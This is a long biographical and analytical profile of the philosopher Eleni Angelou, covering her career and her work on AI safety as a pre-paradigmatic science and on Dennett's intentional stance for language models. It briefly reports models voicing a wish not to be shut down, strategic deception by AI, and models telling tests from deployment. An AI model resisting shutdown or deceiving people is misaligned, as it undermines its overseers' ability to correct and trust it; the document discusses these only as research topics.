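# Eleni Angelou: from philosophy and cognitive science to AI alignment

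## Her path from philosophy of science to AI alignment

Eleni Angelou is a philosopher of science and of cognitive science who works on AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. She is a PhD candidate at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). Since May 2026 she has also been a Research Manager at MATS, a programme in which newer researchers work on AI safety under experienced mentors. Her academic writing applies older frameworks from philosophy and cognitive science to large language models. She first planned to study the brain, then earned a degree in the history and philosophy of science and worked for several years on laws of nature, and AI first appears on her record in 2022.

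A large language model (LLM), such as the models behind chatbots, is a neural network trained to predict and produce text. It first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further, for instance on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output scores well, and developers don't write its goals into it line by line. A model can score well for reasons its developers never wanted, which is a large part of why alignment is hard.

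Researchers can study such a model from outside, by giving it prompts and recording its answers. They can also study what happens inside the trained neural network, which is called interpretability. This involves working out what the network's internal patterns represent and how it gets from its input to its output. In most of her work on AI, Angelou considers how these two kinds of evidence bear on each other.

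### Athens, Thoreau and laws of nature

Angelou writes on her academic page that she once planned to study medicine and the brain, expecting them to answer all her questions. She adds that they would not have done so, but does not say which questions she had in mind or how far the plan got. Her October 2023 CV (Angelou, 2023) lists no medical or neuroscientific study. According to the CV, she studied for a BSc in History and Philosophy of Science at the National and Kapodistrian University of Athens from 2016 to 2020, and took some coursework in philosophy and comparative literature at Harvard in 2016 and 2017.

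That BSc is the only finished degree on the CV. MATS's staff page, *Eleni Angelou*, lists "degrees in history of science and philosophy", but the CV shows one degree covering both fields, a doctorate in progress and a vocational certificate in philosophical life coaching. She has no separate degree in cognitive science, but has specialised in it during her doctorate.

Stathis Psillos, a philosopher of science, supervised Angelou's undergraduate thesis, "Laws of Nature & Accidents". The title refers to an old puzzle about how laws differ from generalisations that just happen to be true. Physicists count it as a law that nothing travels faster than light. It may be equally true, without exception, that every coin in somebody's pocket is silver, but that is an accident. Some philosophers hold that laws constrain what can happen, and others that a law is only a regularity included in the best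 overall summary of the facts. Angelou kept working on the question for several years. She wrote "So You Think There Are Laws in Nature?" for the magazine *Philosophy Now* in 2021, and in March 2022 she gave a talk on nomological eliminativism, the view that philosophers of science can do without the notion of a law. She also worked on causation and the role of intuitions in science during this period.

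Her other early interest was American philosophy. She spent the summer of 2018 as an intern at the Thoreau Institute at Walden Woods in Massachusetts, and in 2020 an Athens publisher published her Greek translation, with an introduction, of Henry David Thoreau's letters to his friend Harrison G. O. Blake. Little of this relates to AI, but a reading group she organised in her last year in Athens looks like preparation in hindsight. The group read Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, and she later used its account of paradigms in a paper on AI safety.

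### The doctorate and the turn to AI

Angelou began her PhD in philosophy at CUNY in 2020 and still describes herself as a PhD candidate on her own page, which she has updated since May 2026. Neither that page nor her CV lists her doctoral supervisor. According to the CV, she was a research assistant to the philosophers Michael Devitt in autumn 2021, on philosophy of science, biology and metaphysics, and John Greenwood in spring 2022, on the philosophy of psychiatry. She then received a student grant for research in cognitive science in 2022. Her 2025 paper in the journal *Erkenntnis* concerns the "triggering" account of innateness, on which, roughly, a trait is innate if experience sets it off rather than teaches it.

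Her conference record places her move to AI roughly between May and October 2022. In May she chaired a workshop on "machine wisdom" at the University of Pittsburgh. In June she was still speaking about intuitions in Glasgow and about lawhood in Lisbon. In late October she gave a talk at the London School of Economics called "Values in Artificial Agents: The Urgency of the Alignment Problem". On her academic page, she explains why she abandoned the brain sciences but not why she later turned to AI.

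In January 2023 she became a visiting doctoral researcher at the Center for Science, Technology, Medicine, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley, though her CUNY profile gives the dates of the visit as 2023–24. In the same year she led a project on machine learning for scientific discovery at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take on research questions about AI risk. Her team was to collect and review papers on models that produce scientific results, such as Minerva, which solves quantitative problems, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The aim was to trace how the abilities needed for scientific reasoning develop, and what they mean for AI risk and alignment research. At the time, she thought AI models might soon do work worthy of a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold's makers received part of the 2024 prize in chemistry. Her CV lists no paper from the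 project, but she returned to its subject, AI systems that do research, three years after the project.

### PIBBSS

In the summer of 2023 Angelou became a fellow of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), an organisation that brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment and is now called Principles of Intelligence. Its founders started with what PIBBSS calls a "bet" that some of what ecologists, neuroscientists, economists, legal theorists and philosophers know about intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems also applies to AI, and that researchers trained only in machine learning would be slow to find it. The organisers are sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake, and because natural systems and AI systems also differ, they want a specific reason for each idea they borrow.

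The programme's first round, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Angelou was not in it, but its shortcomings shaped the round she joined. The organisers judged that six to ten of the fellows made interesting progress on promising research, but that too little of it was written up for others to read during the programme. They suspected this was partly because fellows who needed journal papers for their careers held back shorter write-ups that would have reached alignment researchers sooner.

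The organisers therefore built deadlines into the second round. Nora and Dusan report in *Retrospective* that 18 fellows and 11 mentors took part from mid-June to mid-September 2023. The fellows read about AI risk before the start, worked remotely for the first half and shared an office in Prague for the second. At the start, middle and end, each handed in a report setting out the project's goal, the plan, how the work was supposed to reduce risk and how it was most likely to fail. The summer ended with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The projects varied widely. Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of predatory army ants, looked for unexpected abilities in groups of language models. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked out how liability law might make AI developers pay for the risks they create.

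Angelou began with experiments on how "steerable" base models are, that is, how easily a user can get one to do an intended task through the wording of the prompt alone. Unlike chatbots, base models have not been trained to follow instructions, so a base model given an article and a request for a summary may simply write more of the article. The experimenter has to write a text whose natural continuation is the desired output. When the model fails, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or the prompt failed to bring it out.

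Difficulties of this kind became her main subject. The experiments grew into "An Overview of Problems in the Study of Language Model Behavior", which she presented at the symposium. In it she contrasts two ways of studying LLMs. One resembles behavioural psychology, in which the researcher varies the inputs and records the outputs, and the other resembles neuroscience, in which the researcher examines the mechanism. In separate work that summer, she used the idea of "future-proof science", meaning scientific claims so secure that later research will not overturn them, to ask how mature the various arguments about AI risk are. Most of the fellows had a mentor and a handful worked alone, but Nora and Dusan do not say in the retrospective whether she had one.

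The organisers were pleased with the 2023 programme and thought it better than the previous year's. They reported that fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the 2022 group, that more of them went on to work on AI risk, and that the research output was better. The claim about output can be checked against the list of projects, where only one of the 18 entries has a note that the fellow submitted no written work. The rest of the verdict depends on the organisers' own impressions and on anonymous survey comments they selected. They had no comparison group of similar researchers who did not take part, so their claim that the programme caused career changes is a judgement call. One fellow gave a mixed report on the bet itself, having learned that methods from computational neuroscience do not transfer one-to-one to artificial networks and that some may not translate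 into anything useful, but still thought one such method a good candidate for interpretability.

In a testimonial on the home page of Principles of Intelligence, Angelou warmly credits the programme with linking alignment to a wide range of scholarly fields and with a culture of "genuine truth-seeking and understanding". But organisations choose such testimonials to attract applicants, and she doesn't say what the fellowship changed for her. What she wrote next is better evidence of its effect.

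### Teaching and the dissertation

Angelou listed her specialisms as artificial intelligence and philosophy of science in her 2023 CV. Her CUNY Graduate Center profile, *Eleni Angelou*, lists them as philosophy of AI and philosophy of cognitive science, with general philosophy of science now a secondary competence. Her teaching at Queens College, a CUNY college, shifted in the same direction. She taught Introduction to Philosophy in autumn 2022 and Philosophy and the Challenge of the Future a year later, and has since taught Philosophy 122, on artificial intelligence.

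Angelou's (2025) syllabus, *Phil 122, Queens College, City University of New York, Spring 2025*, starts from what could go wrong if machines act, whereas many introductory courses on AI in philosophy departments start from whether machines can think. The course covers the theoretical and technical difficulties of building AI systems that are safe to deploy and aligned with human values. Students study intelligence and the pursuit of goals, the ethics of creating powerful AI, recent LLMs, and the likelihood of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating pace. They need no previous course in philosophy or computing. Several readings come from *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on controlling advanced AI.

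The dissertation follows on from the PIBBSS project. According to Angelou's research page, it has three chapters, each written as a separate paper, which together are meant to found a philosophy of cognitive science for LLMs. One chapter applies Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs, desires and goals to it. Another adapts David Marr's division of the study of an information-processing system into three levels. "The Complex Correspondence Between Behavior and Algorithm" returns to the contrast she drew in 2023 between studying a model's behaviour and studying its mechanism, and examines how the two relate. Two models can give identical answers using different algorithms, so even a complete record of a model's behaviour may not show which algorithm it uses.

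In all three chapters, Angelou asks what anyone needs to know in order to explain and predict what an LLM does. She insists that this is philosophy of science, not philosophy of mind, and that it doesn't commit her to the claim that LLMs have minds. She goes back to decades-old frameworks because AI changes quickly, and she expects conceptual tools that have stood the test of time to remain useful however the technology develops. This is close to the PIBBSS bet, with philosophy supplying the tools, and it carries the same risk that a tool made for one kind of system will fit another badly. She met this problem herself in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* (2025), an abstract for the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference, where she calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to LLMs.

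Alongside her dissertation, she has worked on evaluating what AI models can do and studying their internals. She co-wrote "A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector", a paper about strategic deception by AI systems, which is one of the capabilities that matter most for safety.

### GovAI and differential technological development

From January to April 2026, Angelou was a Winter Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Fellows carry out a research project in AI governance and get to know others in the field. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, the programme is for people who are strongly considering a career studying or shaping the lasting effects of AI. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) supervised her work on policy for differential technological development and for safely automating AI research and development.

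Differential technological development is the strategy of speeding up protective technologies relative to risky ones, so that safeguards exist by the time people need them. Those who favour it doubt that anyone can stop a dangerous technology for good. In AI, the strategy calls for alignment research to keep pace with the research that makes systems more capable. Automation could upset this balance, because once AI systems do a large share of AI research, whichever kind of research they do best will advance faster.

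Angelou's research page lists no paper from the fellowship. Her Substack post *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* covers the same subject but does not mention GovAI. In it, she describes automated alignment research as giving crucial science to "highly unreliable intelligent systems and hoping for the best", but leaves open whether it is a good idea. She asks what it would involve, because AI companies have made it an explicit goal and some in the field, including OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that human researchers alone cannot make the necessary progress in time.

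Much alignment research, she points out, is ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as writing and debugging complicated code, using computing power and finding good training data. This is a problem for differential development, because an AI system that speeds up this work for an alignment team will also speed it up for a team building a more capable model. The rest of alignment research may be hard to hand over to AI because it may not follow a method that can be written down. Philosophers have long argued about whether such a method, a "logic of scientific discovery", exists. If it doesn't, people cannot simply give a machine instructions for doing science. She expects intuition and research taste to be the hardest parts to compress, but she does not conclude that machines will never have them. Human scientists learn much of their craft from examples, and AI systems might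 do the same from their training data.

Her most useful distinction, taken from engineering, is between verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which means checking that it was the right system to build. If developers train a model on human ratings of its answers, they verify it by checking in a test setting that it does what the ratings reward. To validate it, they have to find out whether those rewards capture what they wanted, including in situations that the tests left out. Angelou thinks that AI systems, even imperfectly aligned ones, could help with verification. She doubts that a partly aligned model could help with validation, because that work means observing a system across many environments and judging whether it has the right objective.

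She states this doubt more than she argues for it, but a model whose own objective is in question is clearly a poor judge of objectives. The two tasks are probably less distinct than she suggests, since a partly aligned model could help with validation by devising thousands of unusual test environments and leaving people to judge the results. Still, if she is broadly right, automation would favour capabilities by default, because capability research mostly comes with a specification, in the form of a benchmark score to beat, while alignment research has to work out what the specification should be. She does not spell out the consequence for policy, which is that a government or company that wanted the two to keep pace would have to make a deliberate effort to advance validation.

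### MATS

Angelou joined MATS in May 2026, the month after the fellowship ended. The programme organises its research into streams, each led by an expert and with its own agenda, methods and mentoring style. MATS's *Stream overview* for the winter 2026 cohort lists streams in the San Francisco Bay Area, London and Washington, D.C., that cover empirical and theoretical research, policy, the security of AI systems and biosecurity.

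MATS describes her job as helping to advance technical AI alignment and governance. Research managers in the programme generally work alongside mentors. The mentor supplies the scientific direction, and the research manager helps fellows plan their projects, keep them moving and write them up. She was a fellow herself in 2023 and had three reports to hand in.

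## AI safety as a science without a paradigm

In the second half of 2022, before her PIBBSS fellowship, Angelou wrote repeatedly about what kind of science AI safety is. The *History & Philosophy of Science* index page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers share early work, lists five short posts by her from August to October. Around the end of the year, she posted a longer paper on the Effective Altruism Forum as a work in progress. In the paper, written for a graduate seminar in philosophy of science, she treats alignment as the central problem of AI safety. Her main claim is that solving it requires the field to reach what Thomas Kuhn called normal science.

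### Kuhn's model

Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. He argued against the view that science grows simply by accumulating facts. In his account, a young field begins with rival schools that disagree about what it studies, so each writer has to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Then somebody produces work so impressive that others drop their own starting points and imitate it. One of Kuhn's examples is Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity. Kuhn used "paradigm" both for such a model achievement and for the theory, methods and standards that a community shares because of it.

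A paradigm leaves much undone, and normal science is the work of filling it in. Researchers stop arguing about foundations and solve puzzles, and when a researcher fails to solve one, colleagues blame the researcher before the theory. If enough results don't fit the paradigm, these anomalies put the field into a crisis, and a new paradigm may replace the old one. Supporters of the two paradigms then partly misunderstand each other, because they use the same words with different meanings. Mass, for example, is a fixed quantity in Newton's physics but a form of energy in Einstein's. Kuhn called this incommensurability. Angelou thinks the meanings of "agency" and "intelligence" may change in the same way, so that a mature science of AI safety would use them in senses with no exact match in older AI research.

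### The field in 2022

She placed AI safety at the stage of rival schools and named three main research directions:

- Assistance games, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed, are models in which a machine has to help a person whose preferences it does not know and must learn from what the person does.
- Agent foundations is the attempt to work out mathematically what an agent is, so that people can predict and control powerful ones.
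- Prosaic alignment, which she illustrates with proposals by the researcher Paul Christiano, means aligning systems built with existing machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence.

Researchers did not agree on which approach was most likely to succeed, and Angelou thought it very doubtful that any of them counted as a paradigm. Researchers also admitted to being confused about their subject. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, wrote in 2021 that the first step of his plan was to "sort out our fundamental confusions about agency". The field also lacked the specialised journals, regular conferences and professorships of an established science, and Stanford had only just introduced a course on alignment. Angelou cites an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on AI safety.

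The admitted confusion is the strongest of this evidence. Rival research directions are weaker evidence, since cancer researchers pursue surgery, drugs and immunotherapy at once without being confused about what a cell is. Angelou knew of this difficulty, because one of her August posts ends with a link to a paper arguing that a science can be mature without being unified. But in the seminar paper she treats unity as part of maturity and doesn't return to the point. Kuhn's model may also fit only some of the field. In *Empirical vs mathematical joints of nature*, a 2024 conversation about how paradigms form, Alex and Elizabeth observe that agent foundations is more like mathematics than science, which makes it unclear what a paradigm there would be.

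### Alchemy and chemistry

That August post, *Alignment's phlogiston*, was a self-described "quick and dirty" reply to Adam Shimi, who had compared alignment with historical sciences such as archaeology. Angelou objected that archaeologists share a view of how to study their subject, even though they cannot observe it as physicists can. She thought alchemy was a closer comparison. Alchemists agreed on their aims (the philosopher's stone, eternal youth and the transmutation of metals) but were deeply confused about their methods and their chances of success. Alignment researchers also share an aim, work under great uncertainty and look for something that does not yet exist and would transform human life. She added that she does not think alignment research is mystical.

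The title refers to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off. Phlogiston does not exist, but the theory gave chemists common problems. One was that metals gain weight when heated in air, although the theory implied that they were losing something. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain with oxygen. Angelou suggested that finding alignment's phlogiston would bring researchers closer to finding its oxygen. A reader replied that chemistry became a science through the discovery of oxidation, the composition of air and the conservation of mass, and wondered whether alignment might one day have a law such as "conservation of interpretability". In the later seminar paper, Angelou still liked the comparison, but wrote that nobody can simply copy what successful scientists did in the past, because that would take a general account of how discovery works,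 which nobody has.

If alignment's first paradigm resembles phlogiston, it will be false, though she does not draw this consequence of her analogy. Chemists could work with a false theory for decades and do little harm, but people who relied on a false theory of alignment to release a very powerful system might not get a second attempt. The analogy also doesn't determine what researchers should do next. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, an essay by another writer, uses the same comparison to recommend against historical study and even against reading the literature, since most past work on alignment is probably as irrelevant as most alchemy.

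### What a paradigm would supply

Angelou draws on Kuhn to list nine things a paradigm would do for AI safety. It would prepare students to become researchers, identify the facts worth establishing more precisely, define the problems, supply criteria for choosing among them, guarantee that the chosen problems have stable solutions, and provide methods and standards for solving them. It would also direct researchers towards quantitative laws, predictions and satisfactory explanations.

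She pays particular attention to scientific laws. Kuhn held that scientists did not find Boyle's law of gases or Coulomb's law of electric force from measurements alone, because they needed a prior commitment to a theory to know what to look for. She expects AI safety to find laws once it has such a commitment. Machine learning offers a partial counterexample to Kuhn's claim. A language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its size, data and computing power increase. Researchers found this largely by measuring many training runs, with little theory to explain it. A follower of Kuhn could answer that they already shared a view of what to measure. Either way, the regularity concerns how well models predict text, and safety researchers would need a comparable one for what models try to do.

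The idea that a paradigm guarantees solutions is harder to accept. Kuhn argued that researchers inside a paradigm can assume their puzzles have answers, whereas pressing problems such as a cure for cancer or a lasting peace may have none. Alignment looks more like one of these problems. Agreement among researchers would not make it solvable, though it might lead them to concentrate on the parts that are. Kuhn warned that a paradigm can cut a community off from socially important problems that do not take the form of puzzles. AI safety could have good journals and steadily rising test scores while its researchers still did not know whether their methods would work on systems more capable than people.

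Kuhn also declined to say that successive paradigms bring science closer to the truth. Angelou reports this, reads him as at least neutral about truth, and leaves the question outside her paper. But the question matters a great deal to her argument, because an AI system's safety depends on what it actually does, and researchers can agree and still be wrong. She claims only that normal science is necessary for solving alignment, not that it is sufficient.

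Whether AI safety needs a paradigm is also open to doubt. Engineers built useful steam engines before anyone had a science of heat, and doctors vaccinated against smallpox before anyone knew what a virus was. Angelou gives part of an answer in *There is no royal road to alignment*, a post from September 2022. She describes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, as engineering, and the attempt to make it safe as science, because in science theory usually comes first. The rest of the answer is that engineers could learn from boilers that burst, while the worst failures of a very powerful AI system might leave nobody able to learn from them.

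Angelou wants to use Kuhn's description of how sciences changed in the past to help change AI safety. But Kuhn's history contains no case of a community that got a paradigm by setting out to have one. Franklin, for example, was trying to understand electricity, not to found a paradigm. Angelou grants much of this. She writes that a group does not acquire a paradigm merely by agreeing on rules, and that researchers can generally understand what was wrong with a field only once a paradigm exists. The second concession weakens her proposal, because it means that Kuhn's model is least informative when AI safety researchers most need guidance. The model is still useful as a diagnosis, since it explains why intelligent people in a young field can disagree about almost everything.

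*Disagreements about alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more modest proposal that does not depend on any theory of scientific revolutions. It recommends that researchers state the assumptions behind each agenda, look for flaws in one another's frameworks and hold conferences on foundations. This would help them understand why they disagree while keeping several agendas alive, which offers some protection against every agenda resting on the same mistake.

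### What philosophers could do

In the seminar paper, Angelou proposes two kinds of work for philosophers. One is clarifying concepts, above all agency, which researchers in agent foundations are trying to model. The other is studying what neural networks are and why they succeed.

One of her examples of the second kind is the psychologist Steven Pinker's argument in the early 2000s that generic neural networks could not support complete human thoughts. He thought they could not tell kinds from individuals, embed one thought in another or reason with "all" and "some". Angelou writes that recent machine learning has proved all these claims false. Modern models do handle such tasks, but Pinker was writing about a "uniform tangle of neurons". The networks in LLMs have a more specialised design, so part of his argument may survive. Engineers overturned the rest by building systems that worked,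 which is more awkward for her proposal.

She raises a similar objection herself, that philosophers of science have rarely sped up a science by clarifying its concepts. She says this would require philosophers to work as scientists and scientists to become more philosophical. She replies that scientists have often acknowledged needing philosophical thinking to ask the right questions. She cites Karl Popper's view that science and philosophy share one method, rational discussion, and notes that AI researchers and philosophers both use concepts such as goals, knowledge and belief. Even a test of machine intelligence such as Alan Turing's, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, requires someone to decide what passing would show.

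This reply is weak because it shows only that philosophy and science overlap. The objection was about speed, and she offers no case in which a philosopher's clarification sped up a science. She had been more doubtful a few months earlier in *There is no royal road to alignment*, where she says that her attempts to make philosophy of science useful for alignment amount to asking for a shortcut, and that the best answer she has found to how to speed up research is the trivial one of building and testing more models. One reader defended philosophy better than she did, arguing that most assumptions in a young field are both implicit and wrong, and that philosophers are good at uncovering them.

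*Who ordered alignment's apple*, also from August 2022, creates a further problem for her proposal. It describes a baseball player who catches balls well without knowing how he does it. When his coach makes the whole team follow a theory of catching, they start to miss. Angelou compares scientists to the player and predicts that one or more insights into alignment will come from trained intuition. She does not say whom the coach represents, but a philosopher of science with a theory of how to do research is an obvious candidate. She is also too hopeful about the scientists, because a player learns from thousands of catches and immediately sees whether each one succeeds, while researchers get no such feedback about systems that do not yet exist.

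Her own career since then fits her condition that philosophers should work as scientists, most clearly in the experiments she ran at PIBBSS. She also published a chapter, "Artificial Intelligence Safety as an Emerging Paradigm", in Ethics Press' *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), edited by the philosopher Steven Gouveia. She argues there that alignment needs its own paradigm because the research goes beyond the usual aims of machine-learning work, and adds that it calls for breakthroughs in ethics. The second point makes sense, since better methods will not tell researchers which goals an AI system ought to have.

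### The field since 2022

Angelou expected the field to overcome its early difficulties soon, and it has largely overcome the institutional ones. Burden et al. (2023) could already call their history of research on extinction-level AI risks *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Habli (2024) wrote *On the Meaning of AI Safety* at a British centre that trains doctoral students in the subject. The Center for AI Safety's page on Cameron Kirk-Giannini, one of its philosophy fellows, lists an AI safety special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. The International Association for Safe & Ethical AI has held conferences, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh co-chaired its programme for 2025 and 2026.

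People have been slower to agree on what counts as using AI safely, and Habli doubts that the field can make fast and lasting progress until they do. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli argue that the word "safety" has expanded to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a broad definition that includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy alongside the field's traditional topics.

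Researchers can disagree about a field's name without disagreeing about its methods, and biologists manage without an agreed definition of life. *Pre-paradigmatic*, an undated note on agent foundations, is more relevant. It reports that people still often describe alignment as lacking agreed concepts, theories and methods, although researchers do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems to explain. If this is right, AI safety has specialised journals and societies before it has a paradigm, whereas Kuhn thought these usually appear when a group first accepts one. The existence of such journals and societies is therefore poor evidence that AI safety has a paradigm.

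Angelou suggested, almost in passing, using AI models to speed up alignment research by reviewing literature, writing summaries and explaining concepts in plainer language. She thought they could help even though they could not yet reliably produce new insights. AI companies now have the more ambitious goal of automating alignment research itself.

Kuhn's model gives a reason to expect alignment to benefit less from automation than other AI research. In normal science, researchers agree on the problems and on what counts as a solution, which makes the work easier to automate. Kuhn also thought that scientists learn their craft mainly by working through accepted examples, not by following rules. A field without a paradigm has no agreed set of examples, which is a problem for Angelou's later suggestion that AI systems might learn the craft in the same way.

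## Treating language models as if they had beliefs and goals

In her seminar paper, Angelou said philosophers should clarify the concepts AI researchers use, including goals and belief. She did some of this herself in *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* (Angelou, 2024), an essay she posted on LessWrong on 1 May 2024 and dedicated to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had recently died. The essay starts from the fact that researchers already talk about what a model "knows" or "wants". She thinks they are right to do so, and that Dennett's work can provide the justification they lack.

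### Dennett's three stances

Dennett described three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, they ignore those details and assume it will do its job, as when they trust an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set. From the intentional stance, they treat it as an agent with beliefs and desires. Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?* that the predictor asks which beliefs and desires the agent ought to have, given its senses, needs and history, and then expects it to act rationally on them. A thirsty animal that can see a pool will probably walk towards it, unless it believes a predator is waiting there. The method doesn't predict which path the animal will take.

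People can take any of the stances towards anything, but often gain nothing by it. In Angelou's example, saying that a hammer wants to drive in nails adds nothing to knowing what hammers are for, so the design stance suits it better. A chess computer's opponent, however, cannot trace the electronics or work out the next move just from knowing that the machine plays chess, and so has to ask what a player who wanted to win would do.

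Dennett argued that people should adopt the intentional stance only if it gives them predictive power they could not feasibly get from the other stances, and that they should ascribe no more detailed beliefs than they need for their predictions. But he also held that a system really does have beliefs if the stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour.

### The argument for language models

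Angelou argues that the intentional stance is the best available tool for explaining what LLMs do. Programmers usually understand ordinary software through what they designed it to do, but developers train an LLM to find its own way of doing a task, a process she compares to raising a child. She infers that the model must have the concepts the task requires. She also argues that its outputs are in practice indistinguishable from a person's, so users do best by treating it as a partner in conversation. Knowing about its graphics cards and network layers hardly helps them write better prompts. Finally, she points out that researchers already describe models in mental terms, as in the name "machine learning".

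Angelou's point about training is fairly weak. One reader objected that she had considered only human designers, when the training process can also count as the designer. An image classifier also learns its task, but describing it as having desires adds little, and it is simpler to say that training shaped it to sort images. Biologists reason the same way about what evolution shaped a wing to do, and Frankish includes such cases in Dennett's design stance.

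Frankish has a better reason for going beyond that stance. People who know that training shaped a chatbot to hold conversations can predict that it will reply appropriately, but not what it will say. They could make the same general prediction about a chatbot trained in a language they could not read, but they would have no idea what its answer would be. To predict the answer, they need to treat the input as a question and the model as something that understands it.

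Angelou's evidence that models perform like people comes from GPT-3, GPT-4 and their contemporaries. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam and did well in tests of working out what other people think. The psychologists Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning, and Angelou reports that it matched or beat human subjects. Binz and Schulz's own conclusions were more mixed, because GPT-3 did very badly at causal reasoning and small changes to a problem could lead it to wrong answers. Other researchers compared Google's LaMDA with children. LaMDA's answers resembled the children's on social and simple moral questions, but it did worse on real-world tasks that may require a child's experience of exploring things. Angelou also claims more generally that nobody can tell a model's outputs from a person's, but the paper she cites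 for this covers only how well models write prompts.

Since these results, models have become agents that carry out long software tasks and prove new theorems. Some of their work no longer resembles what a typical person could produce, yet the intentional stance has become more useful for predicting them. This suggests that resemblance to people was the wrong test of whether the stance applies. The stance can work for a chess computer that doesn't play like a person, and a recording of a human voice has no beliefs even though it sounds exactly like a person.

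Dennett's Martian example, which Angelou borrows, is a better test. Dennett argued that if Martians invaded Earth, people would have to credit them with beliefs and desires, whatever their insides were like, because they had been smart enough to get here. Angelou applies this to LLMs, but adds that the more intelligently they behave, the more people should expect them to have the properties of human minds. That goes beyond Dennett's example, because he gave the Martians beliefs and desires only in his own technical sense, which doesn't imply that they would get bored or fear death.

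### Beliefs, desires and a goal

Angelou puts a model's "beliefs", "desires" and "goal" in quotation marks and explains each differently. The beliefs come from the training text. The model has to pick up regularities in that text to produce new text, and she thinks the resulting statistical representation is ultimately what the model is. She therefore finds it acceptable to say that a model knows something from its training data.

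Her essay has no worked example of a prediction, but Frankish gives one. He asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, where the novelist Honoré de Balzac married, and its answer was Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where a woman called Sally should go to see the town where Balzac, her favourite author, married. Anyone who credits the model with the single belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv can predict the gist of all the answers. The test was informal, and the belief did not predict the model's answers in every conversation, since in another trial it gave Paris as the location of the wedding.

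Her case for attributing desires to models is weaker. She notes that models given certain prompts express a wish not to be shut down. This does not meet Dennett's standard, because a desire has to help predict what the model does as well as what it says about itself. Frankish allows LLMs only one basic desire, which is to play the "chat game" by giving replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. The intentional strategy gives a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he thinks LLMs have no needs. On his account, they have millions of beliefs but never really advise or warn anybody.

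Frankish attributes more desires to people than to chatbots because people's speech is part of a larger pattern of action. When he wrote, chatbots mostly just talked. A model that runs programs and uses websites also acts, so by his reasoning we may now have to attribute more desires to it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take a stricter view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and that LLMs cannot plausibly have these intentions. Angelou's essay contains a partial answer, taken from Dennett. Brains, too, respond to physical and structural features of their inputs that tend to accompany meanings, rather than detecting the meanings directly, and a model trained on a huge amount of human writing might do the same. This shows that being a mechanism does not rule out processing meaning, but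 a critic can still ask whether LLMs do so.

Angelou describes a model's goal as whatever task the user gives it. In a broader sense, she says, its goal is to model text, just as the goal of humans is to reproduce. But this comparison undermines her claim, because evolution shaped people through reproduction and many of them want no children. Likewise, training a model to predict text doesn't show that it wants to do so. *Making the "stance" explicit*, another LessWrong post, warns against inferring what a system wants from what training rewards. Frankish similarly argues that treating a chatbot as wanting to predict the next word would in effect be taking the design stance again.

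### From how researchers talk to how they should talk

Near the end of the essay, Angelou acknowledges that she is moving from description to prescription. She observes that AI researchers speak about LLMs in intentional terms, then claims that this is the best framework for explaining what LLMs do. Researchers do speak this way. Thormann (2026) quotes recent work on AI deception in which they regularly ascribe beliefs and intentions to the systems they study. Philosophers are warier, and *Takeaways from the Eleos Conference on AI Consciousness and Welfare* (2025) criticizes them for hedging even when the intentional stance is clearly useful.

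In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) worries that as models get better at imitating human language, people will see them as more human than they are, and that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage this. He wants researchers to keep reminding themselves how the systems work. Angelou cannot answer him by pointing out that researchers commonly use these words, because he objects to that use.

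In further support of the stance, Angelou says it has let researchers use techniques from human psychology to measure what models can do, and has widened the range of experiments they try. Both are real benefits, although a researcher can give a model a psychology test without deciding whether it believes anything. She adds that the stance has encouraged caution, since people may be dealing with some kind of mind, but this is a benefit only if that possibility is worth taking seriously.

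Her best argument is that some research cannot do without mental terms. Her example is situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used by the public. Deception is a clearer case. Thormann imagines an LLM that has picked up the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji, repeats it to a user and backs it up with a link. The user ends up with a false belief, but the model was mistaken rather than lying. To tell a mistake from a lie, researchers need to talk about what the model takes to be true. The step from description to prescription is justified when mental terms capture something that simpler ones would miss, as in this case and Frankish's, regardless of how often researchers use them.

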